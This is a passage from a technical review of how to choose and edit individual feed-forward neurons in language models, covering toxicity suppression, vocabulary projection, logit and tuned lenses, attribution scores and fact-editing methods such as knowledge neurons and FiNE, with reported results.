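Suau and colleagues' method, AURA, can be written into the weights. It multiplies the input weights and bias of each expert neuron by

1 − 2(AUROC − 0.5)

A neuron with an AUROC of 0.75 is halved, and a perfect detector is silenced. (The method covers every linear layer outside attention, so it also changes some units that are not neurons in the sense used here.)

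On MPT-7B, AURA cut a toxicity score from 0.333 to 0.187 and raised perplexity on Wikipedia from 5.98 to 6.32. On Mistral 7B, toxicity fell from 0.380 to 0.173 and perplexity rose from 6.24 to 6.96. Average accuracy on five reasoning tests stayed at 57.2% in Mistral but fell from 50.4% to 48.0% in Falcon-7B.

The random control gives the best evidence that choosing neurons by AUROC yields useful editing sites. When Suau and colleagues halved the activations of random sets of neurons in MPT-7B, perplexity worsened and toxicity hardly changed. Comparing edits at equal efficacy would not make the random sets look better, because editing them barely had the intended effect.

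The number of neurons and the form of the edit also mattered. In MPT-7B, zeroing every neuron with an AUROC above 0.5 pushed perplexity past 1,000. Zeroing a tuned number of experts did almost no damage but reduced toxicity only 1.1-fold. In Mistral, zeroing a tuned number reduced toxicity more than AURA did (3.7-fold against 2.2-fold) and raised perplexity less (by 0.54 against 0.72). How good a signal looks can therefore depend on the edit it is used with.

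Mondal and colleagues also changed weights using LoRA, which trains a small update to a weight matrix. In the feed-forward layers, they limited the update to selected neurons. For Vietnamese on XNLI, Llama scored 80.2% after they trained the English neurons and 80.1% after they trained the Vietnamese ones. Training random neurons gave similar results. But they also trained the attention layers in every case, and they suspect that this was enough for the task. If so, the experiment could not have distinguished good neurons from bad ones.

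*SCoNE* (Kim and Park, 2026) edits far fewer neurons and aims to help a model answer from retrieved documents when some of them are irrelevant. For each of 100 practice questions, Kim and Park estimate how much each neuron's response to the documents contributes to the correct answer. They also measure variability, the gap between this contribution and its average over the previous three questions. They then take the five neurons that most often rank in the top 50 on both measures and multiply their weights by 7. Llama 3 8B has 458,752 neurons, so the edit changes about one in 92,000.

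Average accuracy over seven question sets rose from 55.1% to 58.9%, while random neurons gave no improvement. Kim and Park also tested each half of the selection rule on three of the sets:

| Selection rule | Natural Questions | SciQ | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 62.81 | 54.10 | 46.55 |
| Contribution only | 64.61 | 54.10 | 50.27 |
| Variability only | 63.52 | 54.70 | 50.25 |
| Both | 66.44 | 57.10 | 52.27 |

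Variability seems to add something to contribution alone, but the gain depends on comparing each question with the few before it. When Kim and Park replaced their measure with the mean absolute deviation, which ignores the order of the questions, all three scores were identical to those for contribution alone. However, they report stable accuracy across different samples of 100 questions.

These scores mainly measure efficacy. The closest thing to a locality check is accuracy on questions for which no retrieved document contained the answer, which the edit raised from 4.4% to 6.8% on Natural Questions and from 15.2% to 19.6% on HotpotQA, but lowered slightly on SciQ. The edit evidently didn't make the model easier to mislead, but these results don't show how much it changed the model's behavior on ordinary text. High variability doesn't guarantee locality either, because a neuron's contribution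 can vary widely between questions while the neuron stays active on unrelated text.

### One neuron, several activation ranges

Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025), in *Neurons Speak in Ranges*, found that a single unit can respond to several concepts at different strengths. In Llama 3.2 3B, one unit's middle range corresponded to technology news. Activations near the bottom of the range also came from world news and sport, and those near the top also came from business. Their units are coordinates of the hidden state in the second-to-last layer, not feed-forward neurons.

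They first compared ways of choosing units by zeroing the top 30% for one emotion and measuring accuracy on that emotion and on the others. In Llama, choosing units by mean absolute activation on the target lowered accuracy by 80.5 percentage points on the target and 51.1 on the others. Choosing them by differences between class means lowered accuracy by 75.1 points on both. This is weak evidence against activation differences, because the score they used adds up the differences between all pairs of classes. It ranks units the same way whichever emotion is the target, so it could hardly have spared the others.

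Their own method zeroes a unit only when its activation is in the range typical of the target concept:

[μ − 2.5σ, μ + 2.5σ]

Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the unit's activation on that concept. The effects on the target were almost the same as for zeroing the whole unit, so the side effects are easy to compare. The table shows accuracy changes in percentage points.

| Model and data | Target, whole unit | Others, whole unit | Target, range only | Others, range only |
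|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, news topics | −87.1 | −15.5 | −84.9 | −6.3 |
| GPT-2, article categories | −81.0 | −15.4 | −78.2 | −1.5 |
| Llama, news topics | −93.4 | −66.0 | −93.5 | −48.4 |
| Llama, article categories | −99.2 | −91.2 | −98.6 | −66.3 |

The range limit also reduced general damage. With the news data, zeroing whole units raised Llama's perplexity on Wikipedia from 7.0 to 12.8, while the range limit raised it only to 8.0. There were exceptions, such as GPT-2 on news topics, where the model's average confidence on the other classes fell by 22.3 points with the range limit and 16.3 without it.

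The collateral damage in Llama remained severe, probably because the ranges for different concepts often coincide. On the emotion data, 42% of the overlaps between pairs of concepts were above 75%. Haider and colleagues zeroed 30% of the layer's units in Llama and 50% in GPT-2, so these results don't show the effect of editing a single neuron.

An ordinary edit to a neuron's write vector cannot target one range of activations, because its effect grows with the activation. To confine the edit to one range, the editor would have to change the neuron's input weights or add a gate. A unit that is nearly always fully off or fully on rarely takes intermediate values that could carry other meanings, which may be one reason crispness predicted locality in Oskin's bounded units.

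### Selectivity, importance and locality

Research on image classifiers once seemed to show that selective units were of little interest. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, measured selectivity as

(μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

where μ_max is a unit's mean activation on its favourite class and μ_rest its mean on all the others. They then silenced units one at a time and recorded the rise in the network's loss. In a small network for handwritten digits, the rank correlation between selectivity and damage was only 0.095. In networks trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, it was −0.428, so silencing the more selective units tended to do less harm.

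A reply, *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018), looked at individual classes. Silencing a unit that responded to beds barely changed overall accuracy but reduced accuracy by more than 10% on some classes in which beds matter, such as bedrooms and youth hostels. *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) objected that silencing units in a trained network cannot show whether the network needed to learn selective units. To test that, Leavitt and Morcos trained networks with a penalty on selectivity. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) reports that the networks did not need selectivity, and that in some cases learning it made them worse.

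These results don't count against selective units as edit sites, because importance was measured as the damage averaged over all inputs, and silencing a unit that is already silent on most inputs can't do much damage on average. If a unit fires on only one of CIFAR-10's ten equally common classes, silencing it can lower overall accuracy by at most ten percentage points, even if the network then misclassifies every image in that class. For someone who wants to change only that class, the small average effect is an advantage. The negative correlation is therefore what we would expect if edits to selective units had more local effects, although Morcos and colleagues did not test targeted edits.

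### The missing measurement

None of these studies compares firing density or selectivity with edit locality neuron by neuron in an ordinary language model. Such a study may exist elsewhere, but the evidence reviewed here for firing selectivity comes from groups of neurons, ranging from five in SCoNE to thousands in the language experiments. Editing a group can cause side effects because a few neurons were badly chosen or because every neuron contributes slightly, and the group's total doesn't distinguish the two. Most of the comparisons also set selected neurons against random ones, which can show that a score finds relevant neurons but not that a better score means fewer side effects.

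A researcher could test this directly by taking neurons with a wide range of firing densities from a single layer of a model such as Llama 3 8B and editing each one separately to promote the same token. They would then compare the edits' off-target KL at matched efficacy, both on general text and on closely related items. Using a single layer would remove the influence of depth. Repeating the test in other layers would show whether any relation between firing density and off-target KL holds throughout the network.

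## Reading a neuron by the words it promotes

Firing statistics describe when a neuron is active, but not what it adds to the residual stream. To find that out, researchers usually use vocabulary projection, which converts the neuron's write vector into a ranked list of tokens. Someone who wants a model to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome could search these lists for neurons that promote "Paris". The lists can help an editor decide what to write into a neuron, but they are a weaker guide to which neurons are responsible for a behaviour, and they don't show when a neuron fires.

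### From a write vector to a list of words

The unembedding matrix has one row for each token in the vocabulary. Multiplying a token's row by a neuron's write vector gives the token a score. The researcher sorts the tokens by score and judges whether the top ones have something in common.

Suppose the residual stream had only three dimensions and the write vector were (2, −1, 1). With made-up unembedding rows, five tokens would score as follows.

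| Token | Unembedding row | Score | Logit change at activation 0.5 | Probability multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rome | (1.0, −0.5, 0.5) | 3.0 | +1.50 | 4.5 |
| Milan | (0.8, −0.4, 0.6) | 2.6 | +1.30 | 3.7 |
| pasta | (0.5, −0.6, 0.4) | 2.0 | +1.00 | 2.7 |
| the | (0.1, 0.1, 0.0) | 0.1 | +0.05 | 1.05 |
| Tokyo | (−0.5, 0.3, −0.2) | −1.5 | −0.75 | 0.47 |

The top three words suggest an Italian theme. At an activation of 0.5, the neuron adds 1.5 to the logit of "Rome", which multiplies its probability by e^1.5, or about 4.5, before the model rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. At an activation of −0.5, it would promote "Tokyo" instead. This calculation covers only the direct effect on the output and ignores the final normalisation and anything later layers do with the write vector.

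Vocabulary projection grew out of the logit lens, a 2020 technique that applies the unembedding to the whole residual stream at a middle layer. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains that the result is what the model would predict if it stopped computing there. In 2021, Geva and others found next-token patterns in the write vectors of upper layers. Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*, then looked for broader concepts at every depth.

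Graduate students in language processing read the top 30 tokens for each of ten neurons sampled per layer from GPT-2 and from a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia. For each neuron, they noted any pattern that at least four of the tokens shared. One list included "drinks", "coffee", "tea", "soda" and "sushi", and another had "kg", "percent", "yards" and "pounds". In GPT-2, 36.7% of the top tokens fitted a pattern, compared with 16% for random vectors with similar statistics. In the Wikipedia model, the figures were 55.1% and 22.7%.

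Real write vectors are therefore more readable than chance, but people also find patterns in meaningless lists, so any count of "readable" neurons needs a random control. The students probably missed some real patterns too, because many tokens are rare words or word fragments.

### Middle layers and the tuned lens

Projection assumes that a middle layer represents each word with the same direction as the output does. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026), a survey of interpretability methods, lists this assumption as the technique's main limitation.

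Oskin (2026), in *Off-Axis, On Purpose*, measured the mismatch in five small, conventional 12-layer transformers. He decoded each feed-forward layer's output and computed the angle between the resulting scores and the model's final logits. For most of the network the angle was about 85°, meaning the two were nearly unrelated. It fell to about 55° only over the last four layers. These angles describe a whole layer's output, so single neurons in the middle layers may still decode to recognisable words other than the predicted one.

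Oskin argues that the separation is useful to the model because attention averages vectors across positions, and averaging them in the output directions would blur neighbouring predictions together. When he rotated these vectors 10° towards the output directions, it did 64 times as much damage as a random rotation of the same size.

The tuned lens corrects for the mismatch with a map learned separately for each layer. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) introduced it because the logit lens failed to give plausible predictions for models such as BLOOM and GPT-Neo. With U for the unembedding and h for the residual stream at a layer, the two methods compute

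logit lens: U · norm(h)

tuned lens: U · norm(Ah + b)

Training adjusts the matrix A and the vector b to minimize the KL divergence between the decoded prediction and the model's final one. According to the *Tuned Lens* documentation, representations may be rotated, shifted or stretched from layer to layer. To read a single write vector w this way, a researcher ranks tokens by UAw instead of Uw. The shift b drops out because it is the same with or without the neuron.

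A learned map is trained to match the final output, so a word can appear in the reading because it tends to follow this kind of activity, even if the neuron doesn't promote it.

Oskin used both lenses on the model he had built to be readable. Given "It was the best of times, it was the", the model answers "worst". The raw lens showed this answer forming only in layers 9 to 11. The tuned lens revealed a unit promoting "worst" in layer 3 and one in layer 5 that decoded to "opposite".

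Of the model's 18,432 feed-forward units, 7,131 (38.7%) decoded to a recognisable category through the raw lens. The share rose to 65.3% when Oskin also accepted readings through the learned lens. The gain was largest in the middle of the network, where the share in one layer rose from 15% to 73%. In the final layer, only about 10% of units were readable. The learned map is almost the identity there, so a mismatch of directions cannot be the reason. Oskin attributes the low share to these units making fine adjustments spread over many tokens.

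The 65.3% may be too high, because a second lens gives every unit a second chance to match a category by luck. But his dictionary had only seven categories, so a unit with a clear theme outside them could count as unreadable.

### Vectors that work through later layers

A write vector can also change the answer without promoting it, by altering what later layers compute. Nadaf (2026), in *Steerable but Not Decodable*, found this with function vectors, which make a model perform a task such as naming a country's capital. Nadaf computed each vector by taking the average residual stream at the end of prompts with worked examples and subtracting the average for prompts without them. Adding the vector to the residual stream of a new prompt often makes the model do the task without examples.

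The study covered 12 tasks on six models with seven to nine billion weights. Some vectors, such as those for plurals and past tenses, steered the model to the right answer more than 90% of the time but projected to fragments such as "deo" and "aber". On average, only 0.3% to 3.5% of a vector's top 50 tokens, depending on the model, were correct answers to any item in its task. A vector that worked by promoting capital cities in general would have scored well on this test.

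Nadaf also checked whether the unsteered model's hidden states contained the answer. In 10 of the 72 combinations of task and model, steering worked even though the logit lens almost never ranked the right answer in its top ten at any layer. For capitals in Llama 3.1 8B, steering reached 88% accuracy, while the logit lens reached at most 5.6%. The reverse pattern appeared in three combinations.

Nadaf tried a version of the tuned lens that could only rescale and shift each coordinate, so it could not undo a rotation. It recovered the answer in one of 14 cases, but this limitation weakens the result as evidence. A small neural network trained as a decoder recovered the answer in five of the ten main cases.

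Nadaf's vectors are steering vectors, not neuron weights, but an active neuron adds its write vector to the residual stream in the same way. Rejecting every neuron with an unreadable output could therefore discard some effective sites. This seems most likely in early layers, where Nadaf's vectors worked best and many later layers can still act on the change.

### The missing input side

Projecting the write vector doesn't show when the neuron fires. Two neurons with the same write vector get the same list of words, even if one fires only on "Eiffel Tower" and the other on every noun. A readable list is therefore not evidence that an edit will stay local. In Oskin's readable model, the more readable units tended to leak more.

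### What to write into the neuron

The simplest vector to write into a chosen neuron is the embedding of the token to promote, which vocabulary projection would map back to that token. Oskin compared this embedding with a direction learned from contexts, which is the average residual stream in texts that mention a concept minus the average in matched texts that don't.

He wanted the edited model to continue a text as if the concept had been mentioned. To get the reference distribution, he put a mention of the concept before the same prompt and recorded the unedited model's predictions. The table gives the KL divergence from that reference, so lower is better.

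| Concept | No edit | Learned direction | Token embedding |
|---|---|---|---|
| France | 0.77 | 0.45 | 13–30 |
| ocean | 0.60 | 0.31 | 13–30 |

The learned direction for France promoted "Paris" and "French", while the embedding mainly promoted the concept's own name. The size of the gap is hard to interpret because a very weak embedding edit would score close to the no-edit value, so results of 13 to 30 must partly reflect the strength of the edit. Oskin also describes the embedding as injected late, when few layers remain to respond to it. The embedding may still be the right choice if the only aim is to make the model output "Rome", but it is a poor way to make the model behave as though Rome were the subject.

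Gradient training also writes token embeddings into neurons. Katz, Belinkov and colleagues (2024), in *Backward Lens*, showed this by projecting gradients into the vocabulary. Consider a neuron in the last layer whose activation at the end of the prompt is a. Leaving out normalisation, one training step towards the target token t changes its write vector by

Δw = ηa [ (1 − p_t) u_t − Σ p_k u_k ]

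where η is the step size, p is a token's current probability, u is its embedding, and the sum runs over all tokens except t. If "Rome" has a probability of 0.02 and "Paris" 0.70, the step adds 0.98 times the embedding of "Rome" and subtracts 0.70 times that of "Paris", both scaled by ηa. The same vector travels back along the residual stream and contributes to the updates in earlier layers, where it mixes with terms that depend on the layers in between.

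The step also adds or subtracts copies of the layer's input in the input weights, which changes how strongly each neuron responds to that input next time. Katz and colleagues call the whole process "imprint and shift" because the input weights take an imprint of the prompt and the write vectors shift towards the target.

A neuron edited this way will tend to decode to "Rome" afterwards, so a readable result is not evidence that the neuron was a good place to edit. Because of the factor a, the step makes the largest changes to neurons that respond strongly to the prompt, whether or not they also respond to other text.

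### How much of a behaviour readable neurons carry

Projection can find neurons that affect what a model writes. Geva and colleagues strengthened ten GPT-2 neurons that promoted suitable words, which cut the toxicity of the model's text by almost half. But such neurons may account for little of the change when training makes a model less toxic.

In *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2025) studied direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. They selected neurons with at least one toxic token, as judged by GPT-4o, among the ten tokens each neuron promotes most. In the model from before DPO, they set these neurons' activations to their post-DPO averages and measured how much of DPO's reduction in toxicity this reproduced. They repeated the test with the 256 neurons whose write vectors best matched a direction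 learned from labelled toxic comments.

| Model | Neurons with toxic top tokens | Share of DPO's effect | Share for the 256 neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium | 59 | 19.7% | 23.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7 | 1.96% | 3.14% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 3 | 0.41% | 2.47% |
| Mistral 7B | 14 | 0.63% | 16.5% |

Seven neurons are 0.0015% of Llama's total, so an effect of 1.96% is large for their number. Projection picks out relevant neurons, but it missed about 80% of the effect in GPT-2 Medium and at least 98% in the three larger models. This doesn't contradict the earlier result with ten neurons, because the test shows which neurons DPO relied on, not what a stronger edit to the readable neurons could achieve.

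Some of the missing effect came from neurons that point away from toxic words. Their top tokens look unremarkable, but some of these neurons decode to swear words when the sign of the write vector is reversed. Yang and colleagues sorted the neurons that lowered toxicity into four groups, by whether the write vector pointed towards or away from toxicity and whether the activation was positive or negative. A search of top tokens alone would miss the two groups that point away from toxicity. Setting the neurons in all four groups to their post-DPO values lowered toxicity more than DPO itself did in GPT-2 Medium and Mistral, and slightly less in the other two models.

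Information from the vocabulary was more useful for deciding which way to push many neurons at once. Yang and colleagues subtracted the average embedding of five friendly words from that of five swear words to get a direction. They shifted the activations of 60% of the neurons by 1% each, up or down depending on how each neuron's write vector aligned with that direction. In Mistral, toxicity fell from 0.507 to 0.162, compared with 0.191 after DPO, and log perplexity barely changed (1.76 to 1.77). A score for word overlap with Wikipedia text fell from 0.221 to 0.200. Llama's toxicity fell from 0.496 to 0.258, but its log perplexity rose from 1.94 to 2.28.

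### Separating the words that a neuron mixes

Vocabulary projection is a practical first step because it uses only the model's weights and requires no text or model runs. It also shows which tokens a write vector affects, which an editor needs to know to lower the score of a memorised email address, as REVS does. The list of tokens is harder to use when one neuron promotes several unrelated groups of words.

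Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva (2026), in *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space*, split such neurons into parts with a method called ROTATE. It relies on kurtosis, which measures how far a few extreme values dominate a set of scores:

Kurt(z) = average over tokens of ((z_t − μ) / σ)⁴

Here z holds the token scores, μ is their mean and σ is their standard deviation. Kurtosis is 3 for normally distributed scores and much higher for a vector that strongly affects a few tokens and barely affects the rest. The median kurtosis of neurons already known to encode a single concept was higher than that of 90% of random neurons from the same layers in Llama 2 7B, and 95% in OLMo 7B.

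ROTATE looks for a rotated copy v of the weight vector w that minimises

−λ log(1 + Kurt(z)) + 1 − cos(v, w)

where z now holds the token scores of v. The first term favours vectors that affect only a few tokens, and the second keeps v close to the original. The method then masks the tokens that stand out and searches again, 50 times for each weight vector. Each result is a "vocabulary channel", ideally with one theme.

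To test the channels, Avrahamy and colleagues took 100 neurons from each of two layers in Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. They removed one channel at a time from a write vector by subtracting its component in that direction:

w_new = w − (w · v)v, with v scaled to length 1

They then inserted the vector into a prompt that leads the model to repeat a word, and counted the tokens the model generated. Removing a channel cut the frequency of its own tokens by 87% to 90%. Removing a different channel from the same neuron raised that frequency by 14% to 24% on average, but the standard deviations were 55 to 60 points, so some channels were probably not cleanly separated.

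The method also works on input weights, so projection can give some information about when a neuron fires. When Avrahamy and colleagues removed the channel that best matched an input, the neuron's activation on that input fell close to zero, while removing other channels barely changed it. They also generated texts to fit each channel's description and tested whether these activated the neuron more than other texts did. Between 46% and 71% of the channels passed, depending on the layer, compared with 33% to 49% for features from sparse autoencoders and 17% to 25% for random channels. In Gemma, a version of ordinary projection that repeatedly took and masked the top tokens did no better than chance.

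An editor could use these channels to remove one theme from a neuron and keep the others, but it is uncertain how well this would work in practice. Avrahamy and colleagues chose layers whose weights align well with the vocabulary. Their removal tests measured the neuron's activation and the words decoded from its write vector, but not the model's predictions on ordinary text.

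## Scoring neurons by their contribution to a particular fact

Vocabulary projection gives a neuron the same list of words on every prompt. Finding the neurons that make a model complete "The Eiffel Tower is located in the city of" with "Paris" requires running the model on that prompt and estimating how much each neuron contributes to the answer. These estimates, called attribution scores, find neurons that affect the answer. But they contain no information about other prompts, so editing methods that use them have to rely on other means for much of their locality.

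### How to compute the score

In the table, a is the neuron's activation at the end of the prompt, w is its write vector, u_t is the unembedding row of the answer token t, and h is the residual stream just before the feed-forward layer adds its output. P(x) is the probability of the answer when the neuron's activation is set to x, and P′ is the slope of P.

| Score | Formula |
|---|---|
| Activation size | \|a\| |
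| Activation times gradient | a · P′(a) |
| Integrated gradients | a · ∫₀¹ P′(αa) dα |
| Direct logit contribution | a · (u_t · w) |
| Log-probability increase | log p(t \| h + aw) − log p(t \| h) |

The size of a neuron's activation shows how strongly it responds, but not whether it makes the answer "Paris" more likely. Multiplying the activation by the gradient shows the direction of the neuron's effect and includes effects that pass through later layers. One forward and one backward pass are enough to score every neuron.

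Activation times gradient can underestimate a neuron's contribution when the model is already confident. Suppose the model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.5 with a certain neuron off, and each unit of activation adds 3 to the log-odds. At an activation of 2, the probability is 0.998 and barely changes with further activation, so activation times gradient is only 0.015. Yet switching the neuron off would lower the probability by about 0.5. Using the logit instead of the probability avoids this particular problem.

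Integrated gradients average the slope over the whole path from zero to the actual activation. Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, approximate the integral with 20 steps. The exact integral equals P(a) − P(0), the probability lost when the neuron is zeroed, by the fundamental theorem of calculus.

Applying this definition one neuron at a time would take over six million model runs per fact in the model the paper used. The paper reports 13.3 seconds, so its code presumably scales many neurons together. In that case, a neuron's score only approximates the effect of zeroing it.

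The direct logit contribution needs only one forward pass, but it doesn't account for later layers or the neuron's effect on other tokens' logits. Yu and Ananiadou (2023), in *Neuron-Level Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, illustrate the second problem with a vocabulary of four tokens whose logits are 1, 2, 3 and 4. A neuron that adds 3, 1, 1 and 1 raises the first token's probability from 0.03 to 0.20. A neuron that adds 6, 4, 4 and 4 has the same effect, although its direct contribution to that token is twice as large.

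Their own score, the log-probability increase, is 1.8 in both cases. It beat seven other one-pass scores in their comparison. In Llama 7B, zeroing the ten highest-scoring neurons cut the average probability of the right answer from 21.5% to 9.2%.

Scores of this kind find the neurons that write the answer, which Yu and Ananiadou call "value neurons", but miss the earlier neurons that activate them. Yu and Ananiadou find these "query neurons" by measuring how well a neuron's write vector matches the input weights of the value neurons. Zeroing 1,000 query neurons in the shallower layers of Llama 7B cut the probability of the right answer by 95%, compared with about 1% for random neurons.

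Query neurons also varied more between facts than value neurons did. On average, 5.2% of the top 300 query neurons recurred in more than half the prompts of one type, such as prompts about capitals, compared with 14.1% for value neurons. Because query neurons are less widely shared, they may be better places for a narrow edit, but direct logit scores miss them, and Yu and Ananiadou could interpret few of them in terms of vocabulary tokens.

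### What a high score implies for an edit

The two factors in a neuron's direct contribution are how strongly it fires on the prompt and how well its current write vector matches the old answer. When the neuron fires strongly, a small change to the write vector is enough for any edit. The match with the old answer matters for removing "Paris" but much less for inserting "Rome", since the edit supplies the new direction.

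Neither factor involves any other prompt. If neurons A and B from the earlier worked example were in the same layer and had the same write vector, every score in the table would be the same for both, even though their predicted side effects differ 2,500-fold.

### Knowledge neurons

Dai and colleagues tested 27,738 facts on BERT, an older model that fills in missing words. Each relation, such as "capital of", had 8.63 phrasings on average. For each phrasing, they kept the neurons that scored at least 20% as high as the top neuron. They then kept only the neurons that appeared in more than a set share of a fact's phrasings, starting at 70% and adjusting the share until a relation averaged two to five neurons per fact.

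The filter is meant to remove neurons that respond to grammar or wording, but it can't remove neurons that contribute to many different facts, because these also pass on every paraphrase. Later work has extended the filter across languages. *One Mind, Many Tongues* (2024) combines scores from equivalent questions in several languages and accounts for uncertainty in those scores. *The Knowledge Microscope* (2025) uses a multilingual version of integrated gradients as its baseline for locating knowledge neurons.

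In BERT, the procedure found an average of 4.13 "knowledge neurons" per fact. Two facts shared an average of 1.23 of these neurons if they had the same relation and 0.09 if they had different relations. Zeroing a fact's neurons lowered the probability of the right answer by 29% in relative terms, and doubling their activations raised it by 31%. When Dai and colleagues chose neurons by activation size instead, zeroing them lowered the probability by 1.5% and doubling their activations lowered it by 1.3%, so a large activation alone is a poor sign of influence.

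To change a fact, the researchers first discarded neurons shared by 10% or more of the facts with the same relation. This filter was meant to limit the edit's effect on other facts and isn't part of the attribution score. They then subtracted the old answer's embedding from each remaining neuron's write vector and added eight times the new answer's embedding. This changed about four neurons, or roughly 3,000 parameters. The new answer became the model's first choice in 34.4% of cases, compared with none when they edited random neurons.

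They also tried to erase whole relations by zeroing the write vectors of the 20 neurons identified most often across a relation's facts. For places of birth, perplexity rose from 1,450 to 2,996 on that relation and only from 120.3 to 121.6 on the others. Erasing work locations affected other relations more: perplexity rose by 141% on the relation and 10% elsewhere. The erasure test had no random control, so it doesn't show how much the choice of neurons helped confine the damage to the target relation.

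### FiNE: a simpler score and a better update

Pan and colleagues call their method Fine-grained Neuron-level Knowledge Editing, or FiNE. It works in three steps:

1. Run the model on the prompt. For each token of the old answer, compute every neuron's direct logit contribution at the last position.
2. Leave out the last three layers, rank the remaining neurons together, and select the top five for each token.
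3. Add a vector to each selected write vector and train these vectors with the objective described earlier, for up to 50 steps or until the new answer's probability reaches 0.9.

In one example, Pan and colleagues change an actress's citizenship from India to Terengganu, a Malaysian state. The top neuron in GPT-J promotes "Delhi", "Gujarat" and "Mumbai". FiNE therefore tends to choose neurons with readable outputs that match the old answer.

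The table gives the percentage of successful edits and the percentage of other facts about the same subject that stayed unchanged.

| Method | GPT-J, success | GPT-J, other facts | Llama 3 8B, success | Llama 3 8B, other facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge neurons | 18.1 | 80.2 | 17.1 | 82.6 |
| ROME | 99.2 | 37.4 | 99.4 | 41.9 |
| MEMIT | 99.5 | 53.2 | 99.1 | 39.5 |
| FiNE | 99.8 | 84.2 | 100.0 | 90.5 |

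The unedited models already score 21.5% and 23.1% on the success measure, so the knowledge-neuron edits achieved nothing, and Pan and colleagues rightly disregard their locality scores. FiNE did less well when the edit added a new answer to a question with several right answers. In Llama 3 it preserved 63.0% of the original answers, although ROME preserved only 31.5%. FiNE also lowered a fluency score from 607 to 567, while ROME lowered it to 591.

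FiNE changes far fewer weights than ROME or MEMIT. In Llama 2 7B, it altered about 97,000 weights per fact, equivalent to 24 write vectors, while ROME changed 45 million and MEMIT 230 million.

Pan and colleagues then kept the update rule but replaced the selected neurons with random ones. "Aliases" is the success rate when the prompt uses another name for the subject.

| Model | Neurons | Success | Aliases | Other facts unchanged |
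|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | selected | 99.8 | 90.6 | 84.2 |
| GPT-J | random | 85.6 | 60.8 | 85.0 |
| Llama 2 7B | selected | 99.9 | 89.8 | 92.6 |
| Llama 2 7B | random | 98.9 | 73.9 | 89.4 |
| Llama 3 8B | selected | 100.0 | 89.6 | 90.5 |
| Llama 3 8B | random | 100.0 | 79.0 | 84.1 |

Neuron selection clearly helped the edit carry over to other names. It had little effect on basic success in the two Llama models, and it accounted for only a small part of FiNE's lead over ROME in locality. The penalty on changed predictions doesn't explain that lead either, since removing it lowered the locality score by less than one point in both Llama models.

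A more likely explanation, given earlier, is that ROME's edit applies almost in full to any prompt with the subject's name. FiNE doesn't tie its change to the name, whichever neurons it edits. The test also favours FiNE because fewer than 1% of the prompts change the subject, so it would rarely detect damage to related subjects such as the Louvre.

### Fine-tuning the top 1% of neurons

Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Editing Memories Through Few Targeted Neurons*, use a causal score. They add noise to the embeddings of the whole prompt, so that the model loses the answer, and then restore one neuron's activation to its original value:

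IE = P(answer | noise, neuron restored) − P(answer | noise)

In two small GPT-2 models, about 1% of neurons had a clearly positive effect on a given fact, but even these effects were tiny. In the plotted example, the strongest neurons restored a few ten-thousandths of probability.

The high-scoring neurons were mostly tied to a relation rather than to a single fact. Zhou and colleagues found that, on average, a relation's most common high-scoring neuron scored highly for 99.4% of that relation's facts in GPT-2 Small and 94.8% in GPT-2 Medium. Some neurons also scored highly for related phrasings, such as "created by" and "developed by". Editing a relation's neuron to change the model's answer about one person's mother tongue therefore risks changing its answers about everyone else's.

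Their editing method, TNF-DA, accounts for this overlap. It fine-tunes the input and output weights of the top 1% of neurons on the new fact, with random text in front of the prompt. It also trains the model to keep its old predictions on prompts with the same relation but other subjects. To save time, it searches only the neurons whose activations the noise changes most.

Even 1% of the neurons in GPT-2 XL, about 3,000, have nearly 10 million weights in total, roughly as many as the single matrix that ROME edits. The results below are percentages for 2,000 edits to that model.

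| Method | Efficacy | Paraphrases | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 96.8 | 70.0 | 30.7 |
| TNF-DA | 98.5 | 87.2 | 79.4 |
| TNF-DA, random neurons | 94.5 | 66.0 | 32.1 |
| TNF-DA, random prompts to preserve | 98.5 | 88.6 | 56.9 |
| ROME | 99.6 | 95.1 | 80.5 |
| MEMIT | 90.2 | 76.4 | 96.0 |

Replacing the selected neurons with random ones lowered specificity by 47 points, whereas the same change in FiNE lowered it by at most six. One possible reason is that random neurons respond weakly to the prompt and need larger changes, like neuron C in the worked example. Zhou and colleagues did find that training converged more slowly with random neurons. But the two methods also differ in how many neurons they edit, whether they change input weights, and which neighbouring facts they test, so the comparison doesn't establish the cause.

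Choosing good neurons did not by itself keep edits specific. When Zhou and colleagues trained the selected neurons without including the prompts whose answers should stay the same, specificity was only 42.1%. They trained until every edit succeeded, which probably lowered specificity further.

### Facts or patterns of expression

Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, argue that these neurons hold patterns of word use rather than facts. They applied Dai and colleagues' search method to grammar, looking for the neurons that help BERT choose between "this", "that", "these" and "those" before a noun.

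The search covered 283 combinations of determiner and noun, with 1,000 sentences for each. It found the same neuron for every combination with "these" or "those", and a second neuron for 93% of the combinations with "this" and 75% of the combinations with "that". These grammar neurons were in the same upper layers as the fact neurons and were about as localised.

Zeroing the plural neuron made plural words such as "several" less likely and most singular words more likely. It also lowered the probability of "scattered", which can describe something singular, as in "scattered rioting", but usually comes before plurals. Niu and colleagues conclude that the neuron tracks how often words occur together, not the grammatical rule.

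Suppressing the neurons they found had little effect on the model's choices, overturning at most 5.2% of its decisions between a grammatical and an ungrammatical sentence. For facts, they cite an earlier evaluation in which edits to knowledge neurons succeeded between 1.7% and 47.9% of the time, depending on the model and dataset.

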